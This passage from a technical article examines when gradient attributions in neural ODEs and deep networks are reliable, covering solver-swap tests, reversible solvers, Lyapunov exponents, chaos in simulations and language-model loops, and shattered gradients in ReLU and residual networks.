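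Ott and colleagues trace the failures to two mechanisms. In a model trained on the spheres with a step of ½, trajectories from different classes crossed, and the final classifier relied on the crossings to separate the classes. With a step of ¼, it could no longer separate them. Even without crossings, small errors can accumulate into a consistent distortion of the final state, which the classifier then uses as a feature. In their constructed example of a rotating flow, a straight line separates the two classes at a step size of about 0.003 but not at 0.0003, so even a step of 0.003 can be too long.

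They also turned the test into a training algorithm:

1. Every 50 training iterations, compute the accuracy on one batch of data with the training solver and with a more accurate solver.
2. If the two accuracies differ by more than 10 percentage points, halve the step size.
3. Otherwise, multiply the step size by 1.1, unless the longer step would itself open a gap of more than 10 points.

The step size repeatedly grows until the model starts to exploit the solver's errors, and then the algorithm reduces it. The table compares the algorithm with a grid search, which trains a separate model at each step size. The rows for MNIST and for a simulated particle come from an earlier version of the work, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*

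| Task | Evaluations at the critical step (grid search) | Accuracy | Average evaluations (algorithm) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric spheres | 65–129 | 98.7% | 100.5 | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17–33 | 54.7% | 21.9 | 55.0% |
| MNIST | 9–16 | 96.5% | 9.8 | 95.6% |
| Particle | 33–65 | 79.0% | 43.3 | 76.5% |

An accuracy of 55% on CIFAR-10 is very low, because the models consisted of a single small neural ODE and a linear classifier. Sander and colleagues got a more encouraging result with stronger residual networks that reuse the same weights within each stage (a group of layers working at one image resolution). These networks had four layers per stage for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Moving their weights into deeper networks is equivalent to swapping the solver for one with a shorter Euler step. After the move, accuracy was at least 94.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 95.3%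 originally, and at least 72% on ImageNet, compared with 73.1%. So some accurate image classifiers behave like flows, at least when their layers share weights.

A model can pass the test without having found the right flow. In the particle task, a particle slides with friction over a landscape with three valleys, and its class is the valley where it stops. The true flow has a point in each valley that attracts the particle. Ott and colleagues' model learned a flow that had no such points and simply pushed the classes into different regions. Its gradients would describe the model's own way of separating the classes rather than the forces on the particle.

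### Whether instability explains the failures

In *Stability-Informed Initialization of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Westny, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) suggest another reason a solver swap might fail. Each solver has its own stability region, and a model trained with one solver may have eigenvalues outside the region of another. They offer this as a possibility and do not test it on Ott and colleagues' models.

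They do show that stability regions shape what a model learns. For each of three solvers, they trained 400 neural ODEs to imitate linear systems whose eigenvalues lay outside the solver's stability region, but the learned eigenvalues stayed inside it. Choosing starting weights with eigenvalues inside the region raised accuracy from 67.6% to 73.3% on a version of CIFAR-10 that feeds in images one pixel at a time.

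However, instability in this sense can't explain why Euler-trained models fail under more accurate solvers. Let w = 1 + hλ be the factor by which an Euler step multiplies a component of the state with eigenvalue λ. The other solvers' factors are then averages of powers of w:

- Half an Euler step: (1 + w)/2
- Midpoint method: (1 + w²)/2
- RK4: 3/8 + w/3 + w²/4 + w⁴/24

If |w| is at most 1, each of these averages also has magnitude at most 1, so a component that was stable in training remains stable after the swap. Ott and colleagues found the drop with solvers of equal or smaller error, although Westny and colleagues describe the test as a swap to an equally or less precise solver. The averages describe a fixed linear system, so they don't rule out transient growth or nonlinear effects. Even so, discretization error seems the better explanation for these results.

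Instability can cause failures in the other direction, because Euler's method amplifies rotations. When hλ is the imaginary unit i, 20 RK4 steps shrink a gradient to 88% of its original length, but 20 Euler steps lengthen it 1,024-fold.

Switching to an unstable solver makes gradients grow, which a bound on their size would detect, but discretization error can change their direction while they remain small. In the earlier example with hλ = −1.5, replacing the single Euler step with two half-steps changes the gradient from −0.5 to 0.0625, although both solvers are stable.

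### The gradient of the solver and the gradient of the flow

A neural ODE has two gradients. The gradient of the solver is the derivative of what the program computes with finite steps, while the gradient of the flow is the derivative of the exact solution. Automatic differentiation, the standard way software computes derivatives, returns the gradient of the solver.

For Euler's method, the gradient from automatic differentiation converges to the gradient of the continuous flow as the steps get shorter. In *Correcting Auto-Differentiation in Neural-ODE Training*, Xu, Chen and Li (2023) show that this can fail for more accurate solvers when the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. They treat the weights as a smooth function of time and ask how strongly the loss depends on them at each moment. The midpoint method uses one set of weights for the trial half-step and another for the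 full step. The first set affects the result only through a small correction, so its gradient is close to zero, while the second set gets the correct value. In Ralston's method, another two-stage solver, the two sets get about ¼ and ¾ of the correct value. In both methods the gradient zigzags over time, and shorter steps don't remove the zigzag.

The zigzag in the gradients is exact for the network as built, because the solver uses some weights more than others. But anyone who scored layers by these gradients would conclude that every second set of weights hardly mattered. Input attributions don't have this problem. Xu and colleagues prove that for two-stage Runge–Kutta methods, the adjoint matches the flow's adjoint with an error proportional to h². The gradient with respect to the input is the adjoint at time zero, so it is accurate too.

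The leapfrog method is a harder case, because each of its steps jumps over the previous state:

xₖ₊₂ = xₖ + 2h · g(xₖ₊₁)

With the leapfrog method, the adjoint itself oscillates between layers. In the extreme case g = 0, with an even number of steps, the final state equals every even-numbered state and does not depend on the odd-numbered ones, so the gradient is 1 at even layers and 0 at odd layers. This attribution is faithful to the solver, because changing an odd-numbered state would not change the final state. But the pattern is meaningless as a description of the flow, which has no odd and even states. The input gradient is again accurate for short steps, because differentiating the leapfrog method gives a leapfrog method for the linearized equation.

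Xu and colleagues remove the oscillation by replacing most weight gradients with an average over three neighbouring layers, weighted ¼, ½ and ¼. The error then falls with h². When they trained a leapfrog network to fit a straight line, the correction reduced the test error from 0.033 to 0.00054.

### Errors from solving backward

Backpropagation needs the state at every layer, and storing all these states takes a lot of memory. Some neural-ODE software stores only the final state and recovers the earlier ones by solving the equation backward. The adjoint calculation then uses Jacobians evaluated at the recovered states, so the result may not be the gradient of either the solver or the flow.

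For x′ = λx, a forward Euler step multiplies the state by 1 + hλ and the same step taken back in time multiplies it by 1 − hλ, so a round trip gives 1 − (hλ)² instead of 1. With λ = −5 and a total time of 1, ten steps each way recover only 5.6% of the starting state, a hundred recover 78%, and a thousand recover 97.5%. This error wouldn't affect the gradient in a linear network, where the Jacobians don't depend on the state, but in a ReLU network it can switch units on or off and change the gradient.

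In *ANODE*, Gholami, Keutzer and Biros (2019) passed an image through one residual block, consisting of a convolution with random weights and a ReLU, and then solved backward from the output. The recovered image looked completely different from the original, and other activation functions and adaptive solvers didn't fix the problem. In their simplest example, dx/dt = −100x over a total time of 1, solving forward and back to within 1% takes about 200,000 steps. The reversed equation multiplies errors by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

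Contraction keeps backpropagated gradients bounded, but it also makes recovering earlier states by running the flow backward unstable. If a flow pulls states together by a factor of at least e^(mT) over a time T, the reversed flow pushes them apart by at least the same factor. The adjoint equation itself doesn't have this problem, because its solution shrinks as it is solved backward in time.

Sander and colleagues show that if the layers' corrections and Jacobians stay bounded as the depth n grows, the error in the recovered states is of order 1/n, even when the layers don't vary smoothly with depth. The constant includes a factor of e^L − 1, so it can be large. The method failed to train a standard 101-layer residual network on ImageNet, even when they used it only in a stage of 23 blocks. Fine-tuning with the method raised accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1% in a network with 100 blocks per stage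 that had started with shared weights.

Attributions rarely need this shortcut, since explaining one prediction takes much less memory than training on large batches. When memory is short, a program can store some of the states and recompute the rest by running the solver forward again. Gholami and colleagues use this technique, called checkpointing, to compute the exact gradient of the solver.

*Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs*, by McCallum and Foster (2024), avoids both the storage and the reconstruction error. Their solver carries two linked copies of the state, y and z. If Ψₕ(x) is the change that an ordinary solver makes to x in one step, then

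yₖ₊₁ = c·yₖ + (1 − c)·zₖ + Ψₕ(zₖ)

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − Ψ₋ₕ(yₖ₊₁)

The second equation gives zₖ from the new pair of states, and the first then gives yₖ. The program therefore recovers every state and computes the solver's gradient exactly, apart from rounding error. In one test, which involved learning an equation for the density of a white dwarf star, this method was at least 2.5 times as fast as checkpointing and used 22 times less memory.

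McCallum and Foster prove that two earlier reversible solvers are unstable at every step size for the decaying test equation. Their own solver is stable for short enough steps when c is below 1. With Euler's method as the base, it is stable when −(1 − c) < hλ < 0. They recommend values of c between 0.99 and 0.999, which make this stability region 0.01 to 0.001 wide, compared with 2 for ordinary Euler. A smaller c would widen the region but amplify rounding errors, because the backward calculation divides by c at every step. A solver can therefore give an exact gradient even when it follows its flow poorly.

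### Swapping solvers to test attributions

Ott and colleagues' test measures accuracy, which can stay the same while attributions change. Suppose a model has two inputs, u and v, and takes one Euler step that leaves v unchanged and multiplies u by −0.5 (hλ = −1.5). The output is the final v plus 0.2 times the final u. At u = v = 1, the output is 0.9 with one full step and about 1.01 with two half-steps. If any positive output means the same class, the prediction doesn't change. But the gradient with respect to u changes from −0.1 to 0.0125, so u, which seemed to count against the prediction, now counts slightly in favour of it.

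A solver-swap test for attributions would therefore compare the scores directly:

1. Compute the outputs and attributions for a set of inputs with the solver used in training.
2. Keep the weights and repeat the calculation with half the step size, with a quarter of it, and with a higher-order solver.
3. Check the outputs first. If they change substantially, the attributions describe different functions.
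4. Where the outputs agree, compare the attributions' signs, rankings and directions.
5. Check that the differences shrink at the rate expected of the solver.

With Euler's method, each time the step is halved, the gradient should change by about half as much as it did the time before. With λ = −1 and a total time of 1, the gradient is 0.316 with four steps, 0.344 with eight and 0.356 with sixteen, so the changes are 0.027 and 0.012. If the changes don't shrink, either the steps are still too long or the model's gradients don't approach those of any flow.

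When a residual network has different weights in each layer, a half-step falls between two layers, so the tester must choose how to compute the correction there. The tester could average either the corrections or the weights of the neighbouring layers, and the alternating network above shows that the choice can matter. If an attribution passes the test with only one of these methods, it depends on the choice of method. The program should also store every state or recompute it exactly, because reconstruction error could otherwise be mistaken for dependence on the solver.

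If different solvers produced the same attribution, a scientist could conclude that it comes from the flow and not from the step size. The attribution could still be unstable from one input to the next, because a smooth flow can carry two nearby inputs to very different states, and every accurate solver would then reproduce the same abrupt change in the gradient.

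## Lyapunov exponents and the growth of small errors

The standard measure of how fast nearby states separate is the Lyapunov exponent. Let σ₁(x) be the largest singular value of J(x), the Jacobian of the final state with respect to the input x. For a network with n layers, the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent at x is

χ(x) = (1/n) ln σ₁(x)

After n layers, a tiny perturbation in the fastest-growing direction is e^(nχ) times its original length, where χ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. If χ is negative, every tiny perturbation shrinks. The other singular values give further exponents in the same way, and for a differential equation the elapsed time replaces n. The contraction bound from the step-size analysis, which lets each layer stretch a vector by at most √q, means that χ is at most ½ ln q.

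For the two layers with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) in the first section, σ₁ is 2.41, so χ = ln(2.41)/2 ≈ 0.44. With ten such layers σ₁ is 10.1 and χ is 0.23, and with a hundred σ₁ is 100 and χ is 0.046. The perturbation keeps growing, but only in proportion to n, so the exponent tends to zero. Classical theory studies the exponent's limit as n goes to infinity, which under broad conditions is the same for almost every starting point. A network has a fixed number of layers, so its exponents differ between inputs, and the total growth e^(nχ) matters more to an attribution than the rate per layer.

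### Ridges along decision boundaries

Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, mapped these exponents for fully connected networks with tanh activations and no residual connections. Their first task was to classify 40,000 points in a plane, with a circle separating the two classes. They varied the networks' width and depth, and every network classified at least 98% of the points correctly. In narrow, deep networks, the largest exponents formed a ridge along the circle, because a small step across the boundary has to change the output by about 1. The ridge sharpened with depth, but the total growth nχ levelled off once the network could separate neighbouring training points from different classes.

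A ten-layer network with one unit per layer shows how a ridge forms. Each layer maps x to tanh(2x), and the sign of the final output gives the class. At x = 0, every layer doubles a small perturbation, so the network's slope is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and χ is ln 2, or 0.69. Starting from x = 0.5, the state moves towards 0.96, where tanh(2x) is nearly flat, so the network's slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and χ is −1.54.

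Storm and colleagues then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units on MNIST, to 98.88% accuracy. To view the 784-dimensional inputs in a plane, they added a two-unit layer before the output and retrained only that layer and the output. The images formed ten clusters, one for each digit. The exponents were small or negative at the cluster centres and much larger at the edges. Along a path of small changes that turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary between the two digits and then fell again.

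Test images with larger exponents were also more likely to be misclassified and had higher predictive uncertainty. Storm and colleagues measured this uncertainty by averaging the class probabilities of ten networks with different starting weights and computing the entropy of the average. The experiments did not test attributions. A network can misclassify an image near a boundary while its gradient correctly identifies the pixels that would change the decision.

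The ridges faded as the networks became wider, because σ₁ approached the same value at every input. Wide networks seem instead to map inputs into a space with so many dimensions that the output layer alone can separate the classes. In a test with two hidden layers of random weights, training only the output layer gave lower errors as the width increased. The networks that people most want to explain have far more than 20 units per layer, so a map of their exponents may show much less.

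Training also pulled the exponents towards zero. Storm and colleagues trained networks with eight layers of 50 units, starting from small, medium and large random weights, which initially gave mostly negative, balanced and mostly positive exponents respectively. After training, the distribution was centred around zero in all three cases. Such a trained network therefore stretches perturbations at some inputs and shrinks them at others, so an average exponent near zero is little help in judging any single attribution.

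### How strong growth affects an attribution's direction

The gradient is Jᵀλₙ, where λₙ is the gradient of the output with respect to the final state. With the singular value decomposition of J, this becomes

∇f(x) = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ · λₙ) vᵢ

The vᵢ are perpendicular directions in the input space, and the uᵢ are the matching directions in the final state. If one singular value is much larger than the rest, almost every choice of λₙ gives a gradient along v₁. The table shows an example with singular values of 10 and 0.1 and a λₙ of length 1.

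| Angle between λₙ and u₁ | Length of the gradient | Angle between the gradient and v₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 0° |
| 45° | 7.07 | 0.6° |
| 80° | 1.74 | 3.2° |
| 89° | 0.20 | 30° |
| 90° | 0.10 | 90° |

An output's gradient stays close to the direction of v₁ unless the output is almost perpendicular to u₁. Strong growth in one direction can therefore fix the direction of an attribution while increasing its size. This makes the attribution steadier but less specific, because the gradients for two competing classes then highlight the same features and differ only in size and sign. The effect should be common in the deep, narrow networks studied by Storm and colleagues, where σ₁ levelled off with depth while the second singular value kept shrinking.

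The sign can still change between inputs. Suppose the first half of a network has these singular values, and two nearby inputs separate only in the second half. The first half then receives different backward signals, say with components (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) along u₁ and u₂. The resulting gradients have components (6, 0.08) and (−6, 0.08) along v₁ and v₂. They lie within 0.8° of the same line but point in nearly opposite directions. A ranking of features by absolute score would barely change, but features that counted in favour of the output would now count against it.

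The direction v₁ also depends on the input. If a small move in the input changes J by a matrix E, then in two dimensions v₁ turns by approximately

(σ₁ · u₁ᵀEv₂ + σ₂ · u₂ᵀEv₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²) radians

If the Jacobian has singular values of 10 and 0.1, a perturbation E of norm 0.1 turns v₁ by at most about 0.6°. A large turn requires a perturbation comparable in size to σ₁. If the singular values are 10 and 9.9, the same E can turn v₁ by roughly a radian, but the attribution turns by no more than about 0.6°, because its length is at least 9.9 and it changes by at most 0.1. An unstable v₁ is therefore a poor sign of an unstable attribution unless the singular values are well separated.

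In Storm and colleagues' deeper networks, the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the ridge, so the gradient turns as the boundary bends. Moving 0.01 along a circular boundary of radius 1 turns the gradient by 0.6°, but moving the same distance around a bend of radius 0.01 turns it by 57°. The maps also seemed to contain isolated points where the stretching falls to zero. The direction is undefined at such a point and changes quickly around it. For example, the gradient of f = x₁² + x₂² has its least stable direction near the origin, where growth is weakest. A step of 0.02 straight through the origin reverses the gradient, while the same step at a distance of 1 turns it by about 1° at most.

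Whether one direction dominates depends on the other exponents as well as the largest. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, trained two differently built neural ODEs to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Both classified the points accurately, and in both the largest exponent formed a ridge along the decision boundary. On the ridge, the first flow stretched perturbations in both directions, while the second stretched them in one direction and squeezed them in the other. Gradients for different outputs are more likely to line up in the second flow.

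### Growth within a bounded range

The table compares three ten-layer networks, each with a single input between 0 and 1. For inputs just above zero, each network has a slope of 1,024 and a Lyapunov exponent of 0.69.

| Each layer maps x to | Slope away from zero | Does the slope change sign? |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1,024 everywhere | Never |
| tanh(2x) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ at x = 0.5 | Never |
| 2x − 4 · ReLU(x − ½) | 1,024 or −1,024 | Every 1/1,024 |

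The layer in the last row is the tent map, which doubles x up to ½ and then descends to zero, so its output stays between 0 and 1. Its exponent is the same at almost every input, but the attribution's sign is useless for predicting the effect of any change in x much larger than a thousandth. The linear network in the first row has the same exponent, and its attribution is the same at every input.

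The difference comes from the range of the output. An output that stays between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1 over a unit interval, so its average slope there can't exceed 1 in size. If the slopes have size 1,024 throughout the interval, they must change sign and almost cancel. On a ridge, large slopes occur only in a narrow strip, so they can all have the same sign. The gradient of the tanh network falls from 1,024 to 350 between x = 0 and x = 0.001, but it stays positive.

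Large Lyapunov exponents are a sign of noisy attributions when they occur for most inputs and the output has a limited range. A deterministic system is typically chaotic when nearby states separate exponentially but stay in a bounded region, and research on differentiating simulations of chaotic systems has found this kind of noise.

In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) trained a controller to swing up and balance a pole on a simulated cart. They computed the gradient of the average cost with respect to the controller's parameters from 1,000 simulated runs with different starting states and noise. When they moved the parameters along one direction, the variance of the gradient across runs rose about 400,000-fold, so an accurate average would have needed roughly 400 million runs. They fixed the random numbers, so each gradient was exact for its own run, but the gradients pointed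 in essentially random directions.

The average cost looked smooth. Parmas and colleagues estimated its slope by changing the parameters by a larger amount, and the result agreed with estimators that use the runs' costs but not their derivatives. An exact derivative can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a moderate change, even when comparing outputs directly works well.

In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, a trained optimization algorithm and a model of packed discs. In the robot task, gradient variance grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. They traced this growth to the product of the step Jacobians. With one set of initial controller weights, many eigenvalues of the step Jacobian had magnitudes above 1, and the gradients exploded. When they multiplied those weights by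 0.01, the eigenvalues stayed close to 1 and the gradients did not explode.

Both studies measured variance across random simulation runs and took derivatives with respect to parameters, whereas attributions use derivatives with respect to a fixed network's input. The two settings are similar when the randomness comes from the starting state, as some of it does in the cart task, but neither study tested attributions. Parmas and colleagues suggest that very deep or recurrent networks could have the same problem, but say they had not yet confirmed this by experiment. Piecewise linear layers do not rule out chaos, since the tent network is made of ReLUs and is chaotic, though Parmas and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks may be less prone to it because linear systems are never chaotic.

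A smaller experiment isolates repeated collisions as a possible source of growth. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) launched a spring-linked chain of point masses at a wall and differentiated the contact energy with respect to the launch velocity, for a set of launches that differed by about one part in a million. With one wall, the chain bounced once and left, and the spread of the gradients stayed about the same. When a second wall behind the chain kept it bouncing, the spread grew about 70-fold between 40 and 1,300 steps, doubling roughly every 200 steps.

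The comparison shows that a gradient's reliability can depend on the path the state takes, even when the equations and solver are the same. Shu and colleagues warn that the comparison does not establish chaos, since they did not measure a Lyapunov exponent. Nor does it show that amplification requires repeated contacts.

Another of their experiments gives a stronger reason to doubt that noise can be detected from the size of a gradient. They computed the gradient of a loss with respect to the stiffness of each spring, once in double precision (about 16 significant digits) and once in single precision (about 7). The total sensitivity of the final positions to the stiffnesses varied only 15-fold over 300 steps, so it did not explode. But the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell to 0.79 after 80 steps and 0.48 after 320. When they repeated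 the experiment on other hardware, the cosine was 0.25 after 320 steps. At 80 steps, the losses computed in the two precisions differed by only about 0.02%.

The rounding mattered mainly in the forward calculation. When Shu and colleagues computed the chain's motion in double precision and only the derivatives in single precision, the cosine stayed above 0.999. Rounding errors in the forward calculation had moved the states slightly, and the gradient at those states pointed in a different direction. Repeating an attribution in higher precision takes little compute and can therefore be a useful check, even when the gradient's length looks normal.

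### Lowering the exponents

Residual connections keep exponents near zero when each layer makes only a small correction. If the Jacobian of every correction has a norm of at most ε, with ε below 1, then each layer's singular values lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the exponents lie between ln(1 − ε) and ln(1 + ε). With ε = 0.02, 50 layers can lengthen a gradient by a factor of at most 2.7 or shrink it to no less than 36% of its length. Without the residual connections, the same 50 layers would shrink it to at most 10⁻⁸⁵ of its length.

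Borkar (2026), in *Exploding and Vanishing Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, argues more generally that adding a residual connection always brings the exponents closer to those of the identity matrix. The model has infinitely many layers, whose Jacobians must be invertible and are drawn independently from one distribution. The layers must also be smooth, which excludes ReLUs.

The general claim that a residual connection moves the exponent closer to zero fails even in one dimension. Suppose each layer multiplies the state by 0.9, so that all states converge to zero, as the model requires. The exponent is ln 0.9, or −0.11. With a residual connection, each layer multiplies the state by 1.9, and the exponent becomes 0.64, which is further from zero. The proof relies on an inequality that says the residual connection lowers the average logarithmic growth, but in this example the connection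 raises it. A layer that multiplies by 0.1 does fit the claim, because the connection moves its exponent from −2.30 to 0.10. The benefit of a residual connection thus depends on the size and direction of the corrections that the layers add, and its presence alone doesn't show that gradients are stable.

Training can also lower the exponents directly. Kuehn and Wöhrer added a penalty for exponents above 0.05 to the training loss of their crescent classifiers. When the penalty covered the whole flow, it lowered the exponents almost equally everywhere, but the predictions barely changed because the final linear layer compensated for the weaker growth. The gradient of the complete model presumably changed little as well. Someone comparing two networks by the exponents of their hidden layers could therefore conclude that one has steadier attributions even though both compute nearly the same function.

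Applying the penalty only to the first fifth of the flow was more useful. It widened the zone of uncertain predictions around the boundary and removed part of the ridge, and the model still separated the classes. Kuehn and Wöhrer report better resistance to adversarial attacks. A wider zone should also make the gradient change more gradually across the boundary, but they did not measure attributions, and their inputs had only two dimensions.

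### Growth across layers and across tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates new text one token at a time. Small errors can grow as they pass through the model's layers and as the model generates more tokens. *Chaos in reason*, by Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), measures both kinds of growth in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and repeats only the layer measurements in a second model with 3.8 billion.

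Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The Jacobians of both blocks had norms above 1 in every layer, so each block could amplify a perturbation. But each block sits inside a residual connection, so the growth across it depends on I + B, where B is the block's Jacobian including the normalization before it. If B multiplies a perturbation in some direction by −1.5, I + B multiplies it by −0.5, which shrinks it. The norms of the block Jacobians therefore don't determine how much a perturbation grows through the network.

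A small perturbation followed through the complete layers grew quickly in the first few, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to the size of the original perturbation, with a fitted power of 0.993 (exact proportionality would give 1). The network's linearization thus predicts how the size of the response scales for perturbations of this size. It may not do so when a whole word is replaced, which is a much larger change, and proportional sizes don't show that the direction of the response stays the same. For very small perturbations, rounding in the 16-bit arithmetic broke the proportionality.

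Errors grew quite differently across tokens. Jaca and colleagues perturbed the numerical representation of a prompt and had the model always choose its most likely next token. In about 90% of cases, the original and perturbed runs produced identical text for a while, and the difference between their internal states could shrink. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged. Because of these sudden divergences, the experiment gave no reliable overall Lyapunov exponent, although Jaca and colleagues regard the sensitivity as a signature of chaos.

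Only error growth across layers affects a single backward pass. An attribution for the next token holds the preceding text fixed. Backpropagation runs through the layers, including the attention links between positions in that text, but not through the choices of earlier tokens. Choosing the most likely token is a step function, whose derivative is zero except at ties, where it is undefined. If a tiny error changes the 30th token, attributions for later tokens apply to a different text, but the gradient for the original text is no noisier.

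A gradient can pass through many generation steps if the model feeds back a continuous quantity instead of a token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studies a loop in which the next input is the average of all token representations, weighted by the model's probabilities for the next token. The derivative of one loop is

(1/T) · Σₚ · J

Here T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, Σₚ is the covariance of the token representations under those probabilities, and J is the Jacobian of the network. If the model has separate input and output representations, a cross-covariance replaces Σₚ. The covariance is large when the probability is spread over tokens with different representations and close to zero when one token has almost all of it, so the final choice between tokens can amplify errors even if the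 layers don't.

Jones found positive exponents in three families of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the smallest model, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops and 7 of 192 periodic ones. Backpropagation through many chaotic loops would multiply their Jacobians, so its gradients could explode like those in the simulations. The result doesn't carry over to ordinary generation, where the input grows as text is added, because the loop keeps the prompt fixed and replaces a single input at each step.

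Errors can also grow during training. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a change of 10⁻⁵ to the weights at a sensitive moment altered 35.7% of the model's top predictions after 200 more steps, although the two runs' validation losses stayed close. Attributions may differ between the two resulting models simply because the models differ, but this growth doesn't make either model's gradients unreliable.

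For growth across layers, the exponent still has to be combined with a measure of consistency. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) propose one in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, which analyses a method that averages a language model's Jacobians over many texts. They treat depth as time and token position as space. For each direction in a hidden layer, they measure how strongly a perturbation grows and how consistent its effect is across texts. Their measure of consistency, context coherence, is the length of the average effect divided by the average length of the effects. It is 1 if every text gives the same effect and close to 0 if the effects cancel.

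In four open models, the leading directions of the averaged Jacobian were more coherent than random directions, and coherence declined steadily from the first direction to later ones. Some directions therefore act similarly in many texts. Ostrow and colleagues also found that an averaged Jacobian can differ greatly from the individual ones, so the gradient for a particular text may not follow the same directions.

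Low coherence across unrelated texts isn't a fault in an attribution, because different texts can call for different explanations. To test attribution stability, the same ratio could use the gradients g at slightly perturbed copies of one input:

‖average of g‖ / average of ‖g‖

This ratio is 1 for the linear and tanh networks in the earlier table because their slopes never change sign. It is close to 0 for the tent network once the perturbations span many thousandths, although the exponent near zero is 0.69 for all three networks.

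## Shattered gradients in networks whose gradients keep a stable size

The tent network's gradient keeps changing sign, but it is also very large. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found that a gradient can be just as erratic without growing. In a deep ReLU network, the gradient can have the same typical size at every depth while the gradients at two different inputs are almost uncorrelated. They call such gradients shattered.

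### From brown noise to white noise

Their simplest experiment used untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced input values between −2 and 2 and plotted it against the input. For a linear network, the plot would be a horizontal line.

With one hidden layer, the plot looks like brown noise, the path of a random walk. The derivative at x is the sum of the output weights of the units active at x. As x increases, more units switch on, and each adds a small random weight to the sum. Neighbouring inputs share most of their active units, so their gradients are similar.

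With 24 layers, the plot looks like white noise, in which each value is independent of its neighbours. The inputs were only about 0.016 apart, but the gradient at one barely helped predict the gradient at the next. A 50-layer residual network fell in between. It used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values to have mean zero and variance one over a batch of inputs, and it multiplied each layer's correction by 0.1.

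### Counting shared paths

Balduzzi and colleagues explain the white noise by counting paths. A path runs from an input unit to the output through one unit in each layer, and it is active if all those units are active. By the chain rule, the gradient is a sum over the active paths, and each path contributes the product of its weights. In an untrained network, the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, so the products for two different paths are uncorrelated. The covariance between the gradients at two inputs therefore depends only on the paths active for both.

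Two layers of four units give 16 paths. If two inputs each activate two units per layer, each input has four active paths. If the inputs have one active unit per layer in common, they share one path, and the correlation between their gradients is ¼.

For L layers of N units, the proof assumes that the two inputs are "typical": each activates half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both, as if coin flips decided every activation. Each input then has (N/2)ᴸ active paths, and the two share (N/4)ᴸ. Weights in ReLU networks usually start with a variance of 2/N, so the product along a path has a variance of (2/N)ᴸ. This gives

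variance of the gradient = (N/2)ᴸ · (2/N)ᴸ = 1

covariance between the two gradients = (N/4)ᴸ · (2/N)ᴸ = 2⁻ᴸ

After 24 layers, the correlation between the gradients at the two inputs is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. This correlation is calculated over random draws of the weights, with the inputs held fixed, but in a wide network with many input features, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients should be close to the same value.

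Even a tight bound on the size of the gradient cannot show that an attribution is stable. The plain network passes a test of gradient size perfectly, because its gradients have a variance of 1 at every depth. But when two gradients have the same length and are uncorrelated, their difference is √2 times as long as either one, so going from one typical input to another changes the attribution by more than its own length.

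The share isn't a quarter in every network. In networks with 100 units per layer, Balduzzi and colleagues found that it stayed near a quarter with batch normalization but rose with depth without it. Deep in the unnormalized networks, most units were either always active or always inactive, and a unit that is always active behaves linearly. Gradients in such networks shatter more slowly than the theorem implies. For perpendicular inputs and very wide layers without biases, a direct calculation gives a correlation of about 0.005 after 24 layers, which is close to zero but far larger than the theorem's 6 × 10⁻⁸.

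### How a slope of constant size keeps reversing

In their 24-layer network, Balduzzi and colleagues subtracted each unit's average over the inputs, which keeps the shared activations near a quarter without rescaling the gradient. For very wide layers of this kind, each layer multiplies the variance of the units' values across inputs by 1 − 1/π, or about 0.68, so after 24 layers the standard deviation is 1% of its starting value. A slope of typical size 1 would soon carry the output outside this narrow range if it kept the same sign, so it must change sign repeatedly. The Lyapunov exponent does not reveal these reversals. It stays close to zero because the slope keeps its size while the output range shrinks, unlike in the tent network, where the slope grew and the range stayed fixed.

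The theorem covers typical pairs of inputs, but attribution stability concerns nearby inputs. In the same centred network, two nearby states stay about the same distance apart while the spread of all the states shrinks, so the angle θ between the two grows by about 21% per layer. Each layer multiplies the correlation between the two inputs' gradients by 1 − θ/π, with θ in radians, because a share θ/π of the units active for one input is inactive for the other. After 24 layers, the correlation is about 0.86 for a starting angle of 0.001 and about 0.28 for a starting angle of 0.01. Even a badly shattered network therefore has stable gradients within a small enough neighbourhood, but that neighbourhood shrinks exponentially with depth.

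### What residual connections change

In a residual network, a path can pass through a layer's units or skip the layer. Without batch normalization, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1, one part for the skip and one for the units. It multiplies the covariance between the gradients at two typical inputs by 1 + ½, because the inputs share the skip but only half of their active units. The correlation between the gradients after L layers is therefore (3/4)ᴸ, which still falls exponentially with depth.

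Batch normalization slows the fall. As the state accumulates corrections, its variance grows, and the normalization divides by a larger number before computing the next correction. Later layers therefore make a smaller relative change. If β is the factor that multiplies each correction, the variance of the gradient is

β²(L − 1) + 1

and the covariance is the product, over l from 1 to L − 1, of

1 + ½ · β² / (β²(l − 1) + 1)

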